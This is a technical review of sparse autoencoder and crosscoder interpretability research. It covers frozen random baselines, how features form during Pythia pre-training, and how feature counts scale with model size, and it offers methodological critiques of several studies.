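This test was hard because the number of dimensions needed for unique recovery grows with k log(m/k), which is about 101 here, and the space had only 100 dimensions. TopK's near-perfect result still shows that recovery was possible, at least when no feature was rare.

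Recovery also varies a good deal with the set-up. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs of five designs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with more general ones. For almost all of these SAEs, the average cosine similarity between latents and the true features they were paired with was between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run their frozen baselines on the artificial data, so neither experiment shows that a trained SAE recovers no more than a frozen one.

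Korznikov and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in the first version of the study, from February 2026. In that abstract, they reported recovery of only 9% for SAEs in general and concluded that SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the revised abstract, they limit the low figure to three of the four designs and blame the evaluation metrics. They now say that their results are not a verdict against SAEs.

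### How a random direction gets a coherent theme

A label describes when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The interpretability score doesn't depend on the latent's decoder direction, so training with a frozen decoder can still produce latents that fire on text with a common theme.

Suppose a base model's hidden state is (1, 0) for passages about deadlines and (0, 1) for passages about measurements. An SAE has two latents with frozen directions, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and may use only one at a time. At its best strength, the first latent reconstructs the deadline state with a squared error of 0.36 and the measurement state with a squared error of 0.64. For the second latent, the two errors are swapped.

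| Hidden state | Error with latent 1 | Error with latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines, (1, 0) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Measurements, (0, 1) | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The encoder lowers the loss by using latent 1 for deadlines and latent 2 for measurements. Both latents then get perfect labels, although neither points along a true feature and the reconstruction loses 36% of each state. The themes come from the base model, which gave all the deadline passages similar states.

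Real SAEs have far more directions to choose from, but the closest match to each feature is worse. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity below 0.1, so many latents have to combine to rebuild the feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder mainly learns to select from a large random dictionary, but they don't claim to have confirmed this.

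Their frozen decoder also depended somewhat on the base model. They drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real hidden states, so the directions tend to lie where those states vary most. Explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when they used uniformly random directions instead.

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. An untrained direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a large partial match is still possible. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, explained variance dropped to 0.69 and causal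 editing to 0.68. Even with so little freedom to move, the directions did far better than fully frozen, uniformly random ones, which scored 0.43 and 0.56.

Training has the least influence on what an SAE's latents detect when the encoder is frozen. Each latent fires when a randomly weighted sum of the hidden state's entries passes a threshold, and training can adjust only the threshold. If such a latent fires mostly on words for kindness, the hidden states for those words must already share a component along that random direction. With tens of thousands of latents, some will point towards such a group of hidden states by chance.

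### Trained and untrained parts together

Korznikov and colleagues read the best-scoring latents from their partly frozen SAEs and found several with abstract themes, including "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". By contrast, the fully trained SAEs that Heap and colleagues ran on untrained models gave mostly single-token latents.

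| | Fully trained SAE | Partly frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained base model | Single-token latents and some abstract ones | Some abstract latents, though the frozen encoder has fewer readable ones |
| Untrained base model | Mostly single-token latents | Not covered by either study |

Abstract latents still appeared when part of the SAE was random, but largely disappeared when the base model was random. This suggests that the abstractness comes from the base model, while the SAE's training mostly affects how accurately and cleanly the latents capture it.

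Sparse probing gives this inference some support, because researchers have used it for both kinds of comparison. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, includes an experiment that trained one set of SAEs on layer 10 of the finished Pythia-1B and another on the same layer of the model with its random starting weights. The SAEs on the finished model did significantly better at sparse probing. Those on the random model did no better than probes on the raw numbers in the hidden state, and sometimes did worse. Probes on the whole hidden state reached 94% accuracy for the finished model and 84% for the random one, so much of the information was linearly readable even in the random model, probably because individual words indicate a text's language or topic.

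The inference still combines studies that differ in almost everything else. Heap and colleagues measured token entropy in Pythia models, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma and Llama and relied on a few latents chosen from the best of each 200. A few good examples can't show whether freezing the SAE made abstract latents rarer. Every SAE in the main comparison was also at least partly trained. Korznikov and colleagues did test SAEs with entirely random weights in a smaller experiment on CLIP, a model that links images with text. Some trained latents were clearer than the random ones at two of the four layers, but many at the other two were ambiguous.

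A single crossed experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take a model, such as Pythia-6.9B, and a copy with random weights at the same scale. On each, they would train three SAEs (one in full, one with a frozen decoder and one with a frozen encoder) and add a fourth whose weights are all random. Dictionary width, sparsity, training text and number of seeds would be the same throughout.

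The main measure would be the share of latents that fire on many different tokens and still have labels that predict where they fire. If abstractness comes from the base model, this share should be clearly higher for the trained model, whichever SAE is used, and close to zero for the untrained model. If it comes from the SAE, a fully trained SAE should find abstract latents in both models. The share might also be high only when both the model and the SAE are trained, which would mean that each contributes something the other can't replace. Linear probes for a few abstract properties, run on the same hidden states, would show whether an SAE had missed any that the model encodes.

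### Replies and defences

Chanin scored one SAE five times, on the Gemma layer that Korznikov and colleagues mainly used, to work out how large a difference between two single scores must be to stand out from the variation between repeated runs of a test. For sparse probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035. The gap of 0.03 between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder is below that, so this version of the test could easily miss a real difference. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012, and the trained SAE's lead of 0.05 is well above it.

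He also found that, on artificial data, sparse probing scores mostly track an SAE's true quality but bunch near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, even though some had recovered the features much better than others. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' complaint about the metrics but weakens the case that trained and frozen SAEs are equally good. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, gave the most reliable results. On another SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. The test's higher scores for SAEs on random Pythia than for those on the finished model therefore deserve little weight.

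Another defence is that groups of latents may capture a concept even if no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues answer that when probes used five latents, the best frozen baseline scored only 3% to 8% below the fully trained autoencoders. They add that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, which a meaningful group would not justify.

In satellite data, too, training the decoder mattered more for reconstruction than for readability. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that each summarise a year of imagery for one small patch of land. They compared the latents with maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. In one dataset, 88% of the trained latents matched at most one group, while a typical number in the original vectors matched 12. An SAE with a frozen random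 decoder was similarly selective, which Benson and colleagues attribute to sparsity, but the trained SAEs left an eighth as much variance unexplained. Most of the trained latents matched none of the groups, so their selectivity doesn't show that they are meaningful.

Trained SAEs have a clearer advantage when a task depends on which latents fire. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) covers tasks such as pairing equivalent terms from two biomedical vocabularies. The researchers compared the trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, giving more weight in both cases to latents that fire rarely. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random version, on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. The random version did worse on these tasks than the original hidden states.

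Training time may matter too. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, after 5% of its training, while most of its directions were still near their random starting points. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, followed SAEs on a small arithmetic model for much longer. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the directions found from different seeds kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs, until they were 2.4 times as similar as random ones. A comparison made as soon as reconstruction levels off could therefore understate what further training adds.

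## Which features appear as a language model is pre-trained?

Features that respond to a single token are present in a language model before training starts. Most other features form after roughly the first 1% of pre-training. The later ones tend to be more complex, but the tendency is modest and the evidence comes from small models.

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, from the untrained network at step 0 to the finished one at step 143,000. Each step trains the model on about 2 million more tokens of text.

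### One set of latents for many checkpoints

Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes it hard to tell when a feature first appears in the model, because two SAEs often learn different latents even from the same hidden states. A latent first found at step 2,000 might reflect a difference between the SAEs rather than a change in the model. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of latents for all the checkpoints together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, and Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied it to checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*.

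All the checkpoints process the same text. If hₜ is the hidden state at checkpoint t, the crosscoder computes

f = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b)

ĥₜ = Dₜ f + cₜ

where σ sets weak values to zero. There is a single list of latent values, f, but each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder. A latent therefore keeps its identity throughout training, while its decoder vector (its column of Dₜ) can change in direction and length. In its simplest form, the loss adds up the following over all checkpoints:

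‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ(f₁ × length of latent 1's vector + f₂ × length of latent 2's vector + …)

The length of a latent's decoder vector at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the feature is present there. Suppose a latent fires at strength 3 on passages about tax. At a late checkpoint, the hidden states for these passages contain 3 units along some direction, so a decoder vector of length 1 reconstructs that component. At an early checkpoint, the hidden states share no component. A vector of length r would then add 9r² to the reconstruction error and 3λr to the sparsity penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

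When a latent covers many words, its best decoder vector at a checkpoint is roughly the average of those words' hidden states. In the earlier example of 20 related words, this average has length about 0.22 in a random network and 0.72 once training has given each pair a cosine similarity of 0.5. The vector for a one-word latent would have length 1 in both cases. So if a latent covers many words and has a long decoder vector, those words' hidden states probably share a direction.

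Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes. For each latent in a small crosscoder, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's hidden states whether the latent fires. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the length of the decoder vector, so a feature was usually easier for a linear probe to detect when its decoder vector was longer.

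### Before and after step 1,000

The two main crosscoders covered 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. One had 98,304 latents and was trained on activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M. The other had 32,768 latents and was trained on activations from layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. *Initialisation features* were present in the random starting network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, then gradually weakened again. *Emergent features* began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points, some abruptly and others slowly. Most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, which is nearly all of the 21 checkpoints at step 1,000 or later.

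The initialisation features match what SAEs find in networks with random weights. Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 model and read through the latents. They found that the initialisation features mostly contained information about individual tokens, and that the more complex patterns were among the emergent features.

The decoder vector of a typical emergent feature also changed direction sharply at step 1,000, so that its directions before and after were nearly at right angles. It then rotated slowly and remained noticeably similar to its final direction. Part of the sharp turn may be trivial, because the vector is short before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short vector may be mostly noise.

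### Why the finished model's dictionary fails on early checkpoints

If a feature's direction changes during training, an SAE trained on the last checkpoint can miss the feature in an earlier checkpoint that already has it. Suppose a feature lies along (1, 0) early in training and along (0, 1) at the end. An SAE trained on the finished model learns a latent that computes ReLU(h₂). Given the early state (3, 0), this latent outputs zero, so the reconstruction loses the feature, although a linear probe trained on early states would find it.

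He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, observed such a failure in the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and they trained sparse dictionaries on these rows in Pythia-160M. A dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint fitted that checkpoint's rows well but failed on rows from early checkpoints.

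The hidden states from early checkpoints had sparse structure. Separate SAEs for each checkpoint could reconstruct them, though with 11% to 14% of their latents active at a time. A crosscoder of the same width, trained on 32 checkpoints, explained nearly as much variance with only 1.9% to 3.5% of its latents active.

The experiment used rows of weights, so it doesn't measure how badly an SAE would fail on early hidden states. But hidden-state directions drift too, so the same problem likely occurs with them. If a finished model's SAE detects no features in an early checkpoint, the early model may still have them.

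### Word statistics first

A model's loss falls fastest in the early steps, when few new features are forming. Ge and colleagues propose that the model is then learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other. They compared Pythia's predictions with these frequencies in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions quickly came close to the frequencies, and the training loss at that time was near the lowest value a model could reach using only these frequencies. Ge and colleagues call this early period the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

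They also measured how much of the hidden-state space the features occupy. For a latent i with decoder vector dᵢ, the measure is

dimensionality of i = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

where uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all latents, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the toy model's pentagon, each of the five features scores 0.4, and the scores add up to the two available dimensions. In Pythia, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point. With the largest crosscoder on Pythia-160M, it reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compresses its initialisation features to make room for emergent ones.

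But some abstractions form during the statistical phase. He and colleagues trained probes on the readout rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy on held-out words rose from 0.50 (chance) at the start of pre-training to 0.87 at the end. By step 1,000, all 35 categories met the study's criterion for being decodable, and 33 improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Learning which words follow each other may be enough to produce these categories, since words for animals tend to occur after similar words.

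By step 512, a probe on the last hidden state of Pythia-6.9B classified sentence subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly. The test nouns were not in the probe's training examples, so it couldn't have relied on memorised words. Some properties shared by many words are therefore linearly readable before step 1,000, even if most emergent features start to form around then.

At step 0, the WordNet probes did no better than chance. The same was true of the probes for several kinds of subject–verb agreement in the wider set of tests. Training therefore probably made these properties linearly readable, and this conclusion doesn't depend on what an SAE finds.

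### Which features come later

Ge and colleagues used simple rules to pick out three kinds of latent in Pythia-6.9B.

| Kind | When it fires | When most of them formed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | On whatever comes after a particular token | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Induction | On a token that occurred earlier in the text, where it helps predict that the same next token will follow again | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |
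| Context-sensitive | On many tokens within one specific kind of text | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 |

The order fits the idea that abstraction takes longer to learn, but it has other possible explanations. Earlier work on induction found that the mechanism depends on parts of the model that attend to the previous token, so the simpler features have to appear first whether or not they are less abstract. The rule for context-sensitive latents measures only how densely they fire in their strongest examples and how rarely they fire elsewhere, so it would accept a latent for a file format as readily as one for an argument.

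Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features in Pythia-160M. Claude scored each feature from its ten strongest examples, on a scale from 1, for a single specific word, to 5, for "diverse contexts unified by an interesting theme". More complex features tended to peak later in training, with a correlation of 0.309 between complexity score and peak step.

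A correlation of 0.309 means that the time at which a feature peaks accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity. Many simple features peak late and many complex ones early. With only 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.48. The sample also left out the initialisation features, which are mostly about single tokens, and including them would probably have strengthened the correlation.

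The ratings are also uncertain. Ten strong examples can make a latent look more coherent than it is, because its weaker activations may be unrelated to the theme of those examples. No human raters checked the scores. Random rating errors would weaken the correlation, but a tendency to see interesting themes in some kinds of text could strengthen or weaken it.

### Features that a task depends on

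Ge and colleagues looked for features that the model uses by estimating how much each latent contributed to a task at every checkpoint. One task was subject–verb agreement in phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a model must match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk".

In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns appeared first. Latents that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later, and the latent that contributed most changed over training. Removing a few tens of the top latents destroyed performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only those largely restored it. Random latents had much less effect.

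The result was weaker for a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the crosscoder's top latents hurt performance, but keeping only those latents did not restore it, so the task depended on much more than them.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) followed agreement in more detail, using crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder covered two or three checkpoints. The Pythia checkpoints came after about 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000).

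Their measure starts with the effect of switching a latent off. Let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. The indirect effect of a latent is

IE = m with the latent off − m with the latent on

A positive value means that the latent helps the model choose correctly. The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, is a checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE at checkpoint t = |IEₜ| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

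If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2, its RelIE values are its shares of the total, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by switching off the top ten latents one at a time. In Pythia-1B, RelIE had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured effects, while a similar ratio based on decoder length had 0.79. RelIE's high correlation is expected because it estimates the same quantity. The lower correlation for decoder length is more informative, because it means that a feature's strength at a checkpoint is only a rough guide to how much the model relies on it.

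These are some of the latents from the three-way comparison in Pythia-1B:

| What the latent responds to | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
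| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Line breaks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for particular tokens give way to detectors for grammatical categories during pre-training. They wrote the feature descriptions themselves, but without seeing the RelIE values, so they couldn't have shaped them to fit the trend.

Their full lists do not fit the conclusion neatly. Of the nine Pythia latents specific to the last checkpoint, two detect line breaks, one detects first names and one has no description. OLMo's last checkpoint, after 3 trillion tokens, has seven such latents, of which three detect line breaks and two have no description. A latent for nouns formed from verbs appears late in Pythia but matters only at the earliest of the three OLMo checkpoints. In a separate crosscoder for two Pythia checkpoints, a latent for plural nouns that refer to groups of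 people is specific to the 1-billion-token checkpoint, but the three-checkpoint crosscoder places a very similar latent at 4 billion tokens.

BLOOM is a better test of abstraction because it was trained on text in many languages. After 550 million tokens of training, separate latents respond to the French "et" and the English "that". By 6 billion tokens, one latent responds to relative pronouns in five languages, including Arabic. Another responds to words for "boss", such as "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", and to a Hindi word with a similar meaning. The Hindi word is in a different script, so spelling can't explain the whole group.

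Bayazit and colleagues also counted how many of the ten most important latents each pair of languages shared. The overlap dipped slightly for some languages midway through training but ended clearly higher than it started, especially for languages in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, and most of Hindi's overlap came from simple latents for punctuation and brackets.

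All of these measures depend on the model's output, so they can detect a feature later than a probe of the hidden states would. At step 512, the probe on Pythia-6.9B could already identify singular and plural subjects, but the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. He and colleagues attribute this lag partly to the readout, which also has to be learned. In four small models they trained, a faster learning rate for the readout alone closed a similar gap sooner. A rise in RelIE can therefore mean that the model has learned a feature, or that it has learned to use one it already had.

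### Features form gradually and keep moving

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a different method, SAE-Track. They trained an ordinary SAE on the first checkpoint, then initialized the SAE for each later checkpoint with the weights of the previous SAE. Each later SAE needed less than a twentieth of the usual training, and a latent could keep its index from one SAE to the next. The main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

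The latents in a sample of 256 followed three patterns during training. Some responded to the same token throughout. Some switched from one token to another, or from a token to a broader concept. Others began as noise and gradually settled on a token or a concept. Training therefore adds single-token features as well as abstract ones.

To measure how a feature forms, Xu and colleagues took the 25 passages that activated a latent most strongly at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculated

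progress = average similarity of the 25 hidden states − average similarity of random hidden states

Similarity here means cosine similarity. For single-token latents, progress was usually high from the start, because all 25 passages contain the same token. For latents that follow a concept, progress started lower and rose gradually before levelling off. Latents for variants of a word, such as "arrive" and "arrives", often fell in between.

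The researchers chose passages that the finished model groups together, so the measure was bound to end high and couldn't detect groups that existed only early in training. But they chose the passages in the same way for both kinds of latent, so the selection doesn't explain why only the single-token latents started high. The hidden states for the concept latents had to move closer together during training.

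The directions of the latents kept changing after their meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training. This was also true of latents that responded to the same token throughout. Using the finished model's dictionary on earlier checkpoints could therefore give wrong readings even for features that were present from the beginning.

### Could the late abstractions be an artefact?

Crosscoders can also learn a new latent for a concept the model already represents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that respond to long stretches of repeated text, each present in a different period of training. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of these latents, so the concept was present for most of training. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more latents, each for a different period.

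They say such cases are rare and occur mainly among latents that fire densely. But context-sensitive latents are dense by definition, so some of their late dates may come from this splitting. The WordNet and subject-number probes don't have this problem, because their labels stay the same at every checkpoint.

The results also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder is trained on. He et al. classified 24% of the features in Pythia-1B's readout as strong early and weaker later. When they trained a new crosscoder on the same model without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. Ge et al. got nearly the same overall pattern after removing every second checkpoint, but this still left some early checkpoints in. The share of initialisation features that fade is therefore less certain than the growth of the emergent ones.

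Most of the detailed results also come from one layer per model, though Ge and colleagues trained smaller crosscoders on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Most middle layers followed the same pattern as layer 6. In the first two layers, however, most features were present from initialisation, so looking only at those layers would suggest that training adds little. The study examined only layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B.

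The main pattern held across two other random seeds of Pythia-160M, a GPT-2 model, and a different text dataset for the crosscoder. These models are all small, and larger ones are hard to study this way. Xu and colleagues point out that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have no public intermediate checkpoints, and Ge and colleagues found that OLMo and BLOOM lack the early checkpoints needed to see the turning point.

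The abstractions in these studies are also fairly basic. Subject number, word categories and words for "boss" all cover many different tokens, but they are much closer to the surface of the text than deception is. None of the four studies measures when a concept as abstract as deception appears during pre-training. Doing so for deception would require labelled examples, a probe at every checkpoint and probably a larger model than Pythia.

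## Do larger models yield more features, or more abstract ones?

Larger base models need wider SAE dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction accuracy, and there is some evidence that they share more of their features across languages. Researchers have also counted more features in larger models, but their experiments changed the SAE along with the model or measured small models with a large model's dictionary, so the counts are weak evidence about what the models had learned.

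### Number, variety and abstractness

People who say that a larger model has "richer" features may have any of three things in mind.

The number of features is the number of latents that pass some test, such as firing often enough or having an accurate label. It can't exceed the dictionary width, so a researcher can often raise it by training a wider SAE on the same model.

*Variety* is how many different things the latents respond to. An SAE that divides the circle of weekdays into 40 short arcs has 40 latents but covers only one subject. Researchers can measure variety by listing concepts in advance and checking how many have a latent.

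*Abstractness* depends on what each latent responds to. A larger model could add thousands of latents for rare surnames without adding any abstract ones. Two useful signs of abstractness are high token entropy combined with a good label, and activity on translations of the same sentence into languages that share no words or script.

### Ten sizes of Pythia on exam questions

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a sharp threshold in model size. They compared the fully trained versions of ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 26,074 multiple-choice questions from the exam collections MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They gave each model the questions and answer options, without indicating which option was correct, and recorded the hidden state at the last token.

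Sawmya and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 512 latents on the states of the 12-billion-parameter model. Only one latent could be active at a time, and only 211 ever fired. This is a tiny dictionary for states with 5,120 dimensions. They chose it because it gave the most accurate labels among the settings they tried, and because they wanted broad subjects rather than fine detail.

A language model labelled each latent using ten questions that activated it, then judged whether the label fitted ten other questions, five of which activated the latent. The researchers kept only latents with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines recall (the share of activating questions judged to fit the label) and precision (the share of questions judged to fit that did activate the latent). A latent could therefore pass with one false positive but not with one false negative.

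They then matched latents to subjects by using a text-embedding model to compare each latent's label with the subject's name. The matches for physics included "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Heat Transfer and Efficiency". History had only three matches, "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". Any result for history is therefore about three latents that are only loosely related to the subject.

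The SAE can't read the smaller models directly, because their hidden states have fewer dimensions and arbitrary axes. Sawmya and colleagues therefore rotated each smaller model's states into the space of the 12B model. If X is the table of a smaller model's states, with one row per question, and Y is the same table for the 12B model, they looked for the W that minimises

‖X W − Y‖

W may turn the whole cloud of states but may not stretch it, so the angle between any two questions stays the same.

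Below 200 million parameters, the models activated fewer than 5% of the labelled concepts. The 410M model activated about 95%, a jump of 92.9 percentage points from the 160M model. All models with at least 2.8 billion parameters activated more than 98%. In biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, the share of active concepts rose from at most 10% to at least 90% between 160M and 410M. Business was the exception, with some concepts already active in the two smallest models and a share that became stable only above 1 billion parameters.

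Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts, and that smaller models use their parameters for surface statistics instead. If so, a weak model would yield hardly any of the features that a strong one does, which would strongly support the broad claim.

### How a borrowed dictionary can create a threshold

The SAE learned its latents from the 12B model alone, so the jump could reflect how well each smaller model's states fit those latents. This explanation is more likely because every state must activate exactly one latent, even in the smallest model. A low score therefore means that the small model's states all activated only a few latents.

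An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the large model places law questions at (1, 0) and physics questions at (0, 1), and its SAE has a third latent, along (0.71, 0.71), for questions that mix the two subjects. A small model also separates law from physics, but its two groups of states are only 20 degrees apart, compared with 90 in the large model. The best rotation centres the small model's groups between the large model's two groups.

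| Hidden state | Law latent | Physics latent | Mixed latent | Latent that stays active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, law: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | Law |
| Large model, physics: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | Physics |
| Small model, law: (0.82, 0.57) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.98 | Mixed |
| Small model, physics: (0.57, 0.82) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.98 | Mixed |

Neither subject's latent fires for the small model, so the model scores zero out of two. But a linear probe computing h₁ − h₂ would always tell the subjects apart, and an SAE trained on the small model's own states could give each subject a latent.

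In this example, a gradual change also produces a sudden jump in the score. The autoencoder learns the mixed latent as long as the two groups are less than 45 degrees apart. If one model separates them by 40 degrees and a slightly larger one by 50, the score goes from zero to two out of two.

Sawmya and colleagues checked their rotations with two measures of similarity. Linear CKA, which compares the overall pattern of dot products between questions, was above 0.90 even for the smallest model. The second measure takes the cosine similarity of every pair of questions in each model and correlates the two sets of values. This correlation was only 0.34 for the 14M model, rose sharply from the 410M model onward, and was above 0.95 for models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

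These figures measure how similarly two models arrange the questions. The paper takes them as confirmation that the rotation preserved the geometry of the states, but a rotation never changes dot products or cosines, so both measures would give the same values without any alignment. On the more local measure, similarity to the 12B model starts to rise sharply at the model size where the concepts appear, as we would expect if the score reflected fit to the 12B model's dictionary.

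The jump is still meaningful, because the models below 200M do seem to arrange exam questions differently from the 12B model. They may know less, or they may represent the same subjects in a different geometric arrangement. Training a separate linear probe for each subject at every model size would help distinguish these explanations. The probes would probably succeed well below 410M, since probes could recover a good deal about a text's topic or language even from a randomly initialised Pythia-1B.

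Models below the supposed threshold also have plenty of features. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder found latents for plural nouns in Pythia-160M. Leask and colleagues decomposed the Albert Einstein latent from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. These examples show that an SAE can find much more in a model of this size when it learns from that model's own states, although the latents do not represent exam subjects.

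Researchers could test the threshold more directly by training the SAE on the 160M model instead and rotating the 12B model's states into its space. If the 12B model activated only a small share of the 160M model's concepts, the method would mostly be measuring how different the models are.

### The same dictionary across training and depth

Sawmya and colleagues also applied the finished 12B model's SAE to 25 of that model's checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

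The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points before rising by 55.9 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features during the decline, or that training was temporarily less effective.

The dip is easier to explain as a measurement problem than as lost knowledge. Feature directions drift during training, and because each question activates only one latent, a small drift could move a whole group of questions from one latent to another. The late rise therefore doesn't reliably show when the model learned each subject.

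The order in which subjects appeared during training is also hard to interpret. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active concepts from the first steps, when the network had learned almost nothing. The SAE has to assign every state to some latent, so a few subject latents will fire by accident. History, biology, chemistry and business had no active concepts until about step 10,000. Business was among the last subjects to appear during training, although it was the first to appear as models grew. If both orders reflected how hard a subject is to learn, we would expect them to agree better.

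The results for depth give another reason for caution. Within the finished 12B model, the latents for most subjects fired strongly in the first three layers, barely fired in the middle layers, and fired again at the last one. The middle layers must still carry information about the subjects, because the last layer gets all its information about a question through them. So this kind of measurement can miss a concept the model has, even when size and training stay the same.

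### Counting latents on four models

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE on each of four instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families. This avoids using a dictionary trained on a different model.

Their SAE doesn't read a fixed layer. For each token, it takes the hidden state from whichever layer matters most for the next prediction. To find that layer, they calculate

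score of a layer = gradient · hidden state

where the gradient shows how the log-probability of the next token would change with each number in the state. The score estimates how far that log-probability would fall if the whole state were zero. After rescaling the scores, the method picks the layer with the highest one, considering only layers between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model.

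Zeng and colleagues count a latent as an "interpretable feature" if its strength exceeds 15 in at least four contexts across 10 million tokens of text, although this rule doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret it.

| Base model | Latents in the SAE | Active per token | Latents counted | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
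| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

The count grows about 32-fold while the number of parameters grows 16-fold. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models contain more factors for an SAE to separate.

Much of the growth in the feature count could come from the larger SAEs. Each SAE has eight latents per dimension, so the largest model's SAE has more than four times as many latents as the smallest model's, and four times as many are active at once. Between the two Llama models, the feature count rises by a factor of 2.6, but the number of latents doubles, and the share of latents counted rises only from 32% to 43%.

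The jump from 6% to 32% between the two smallest models, which also belong to different families, may be partly due to the fixed strength threshold of 15. The method rescales each hidden state so that its squared length equals its number of dimensions, which is 896 for the smallest model and 4,096 for the largest. If a latent writes back a vector of length 1, as in most TopK SAEs, a strength of 15 contributes 15², or 225, to that squared length. This is 25% of the total in the smallest model, 11% in Llama-3.2-1B and 5.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, so a latent in the smallest model must contribute a much larger share to count. In that model, 99.9% of latents fired at least once, so the low count mainly reflects the strength requirement.

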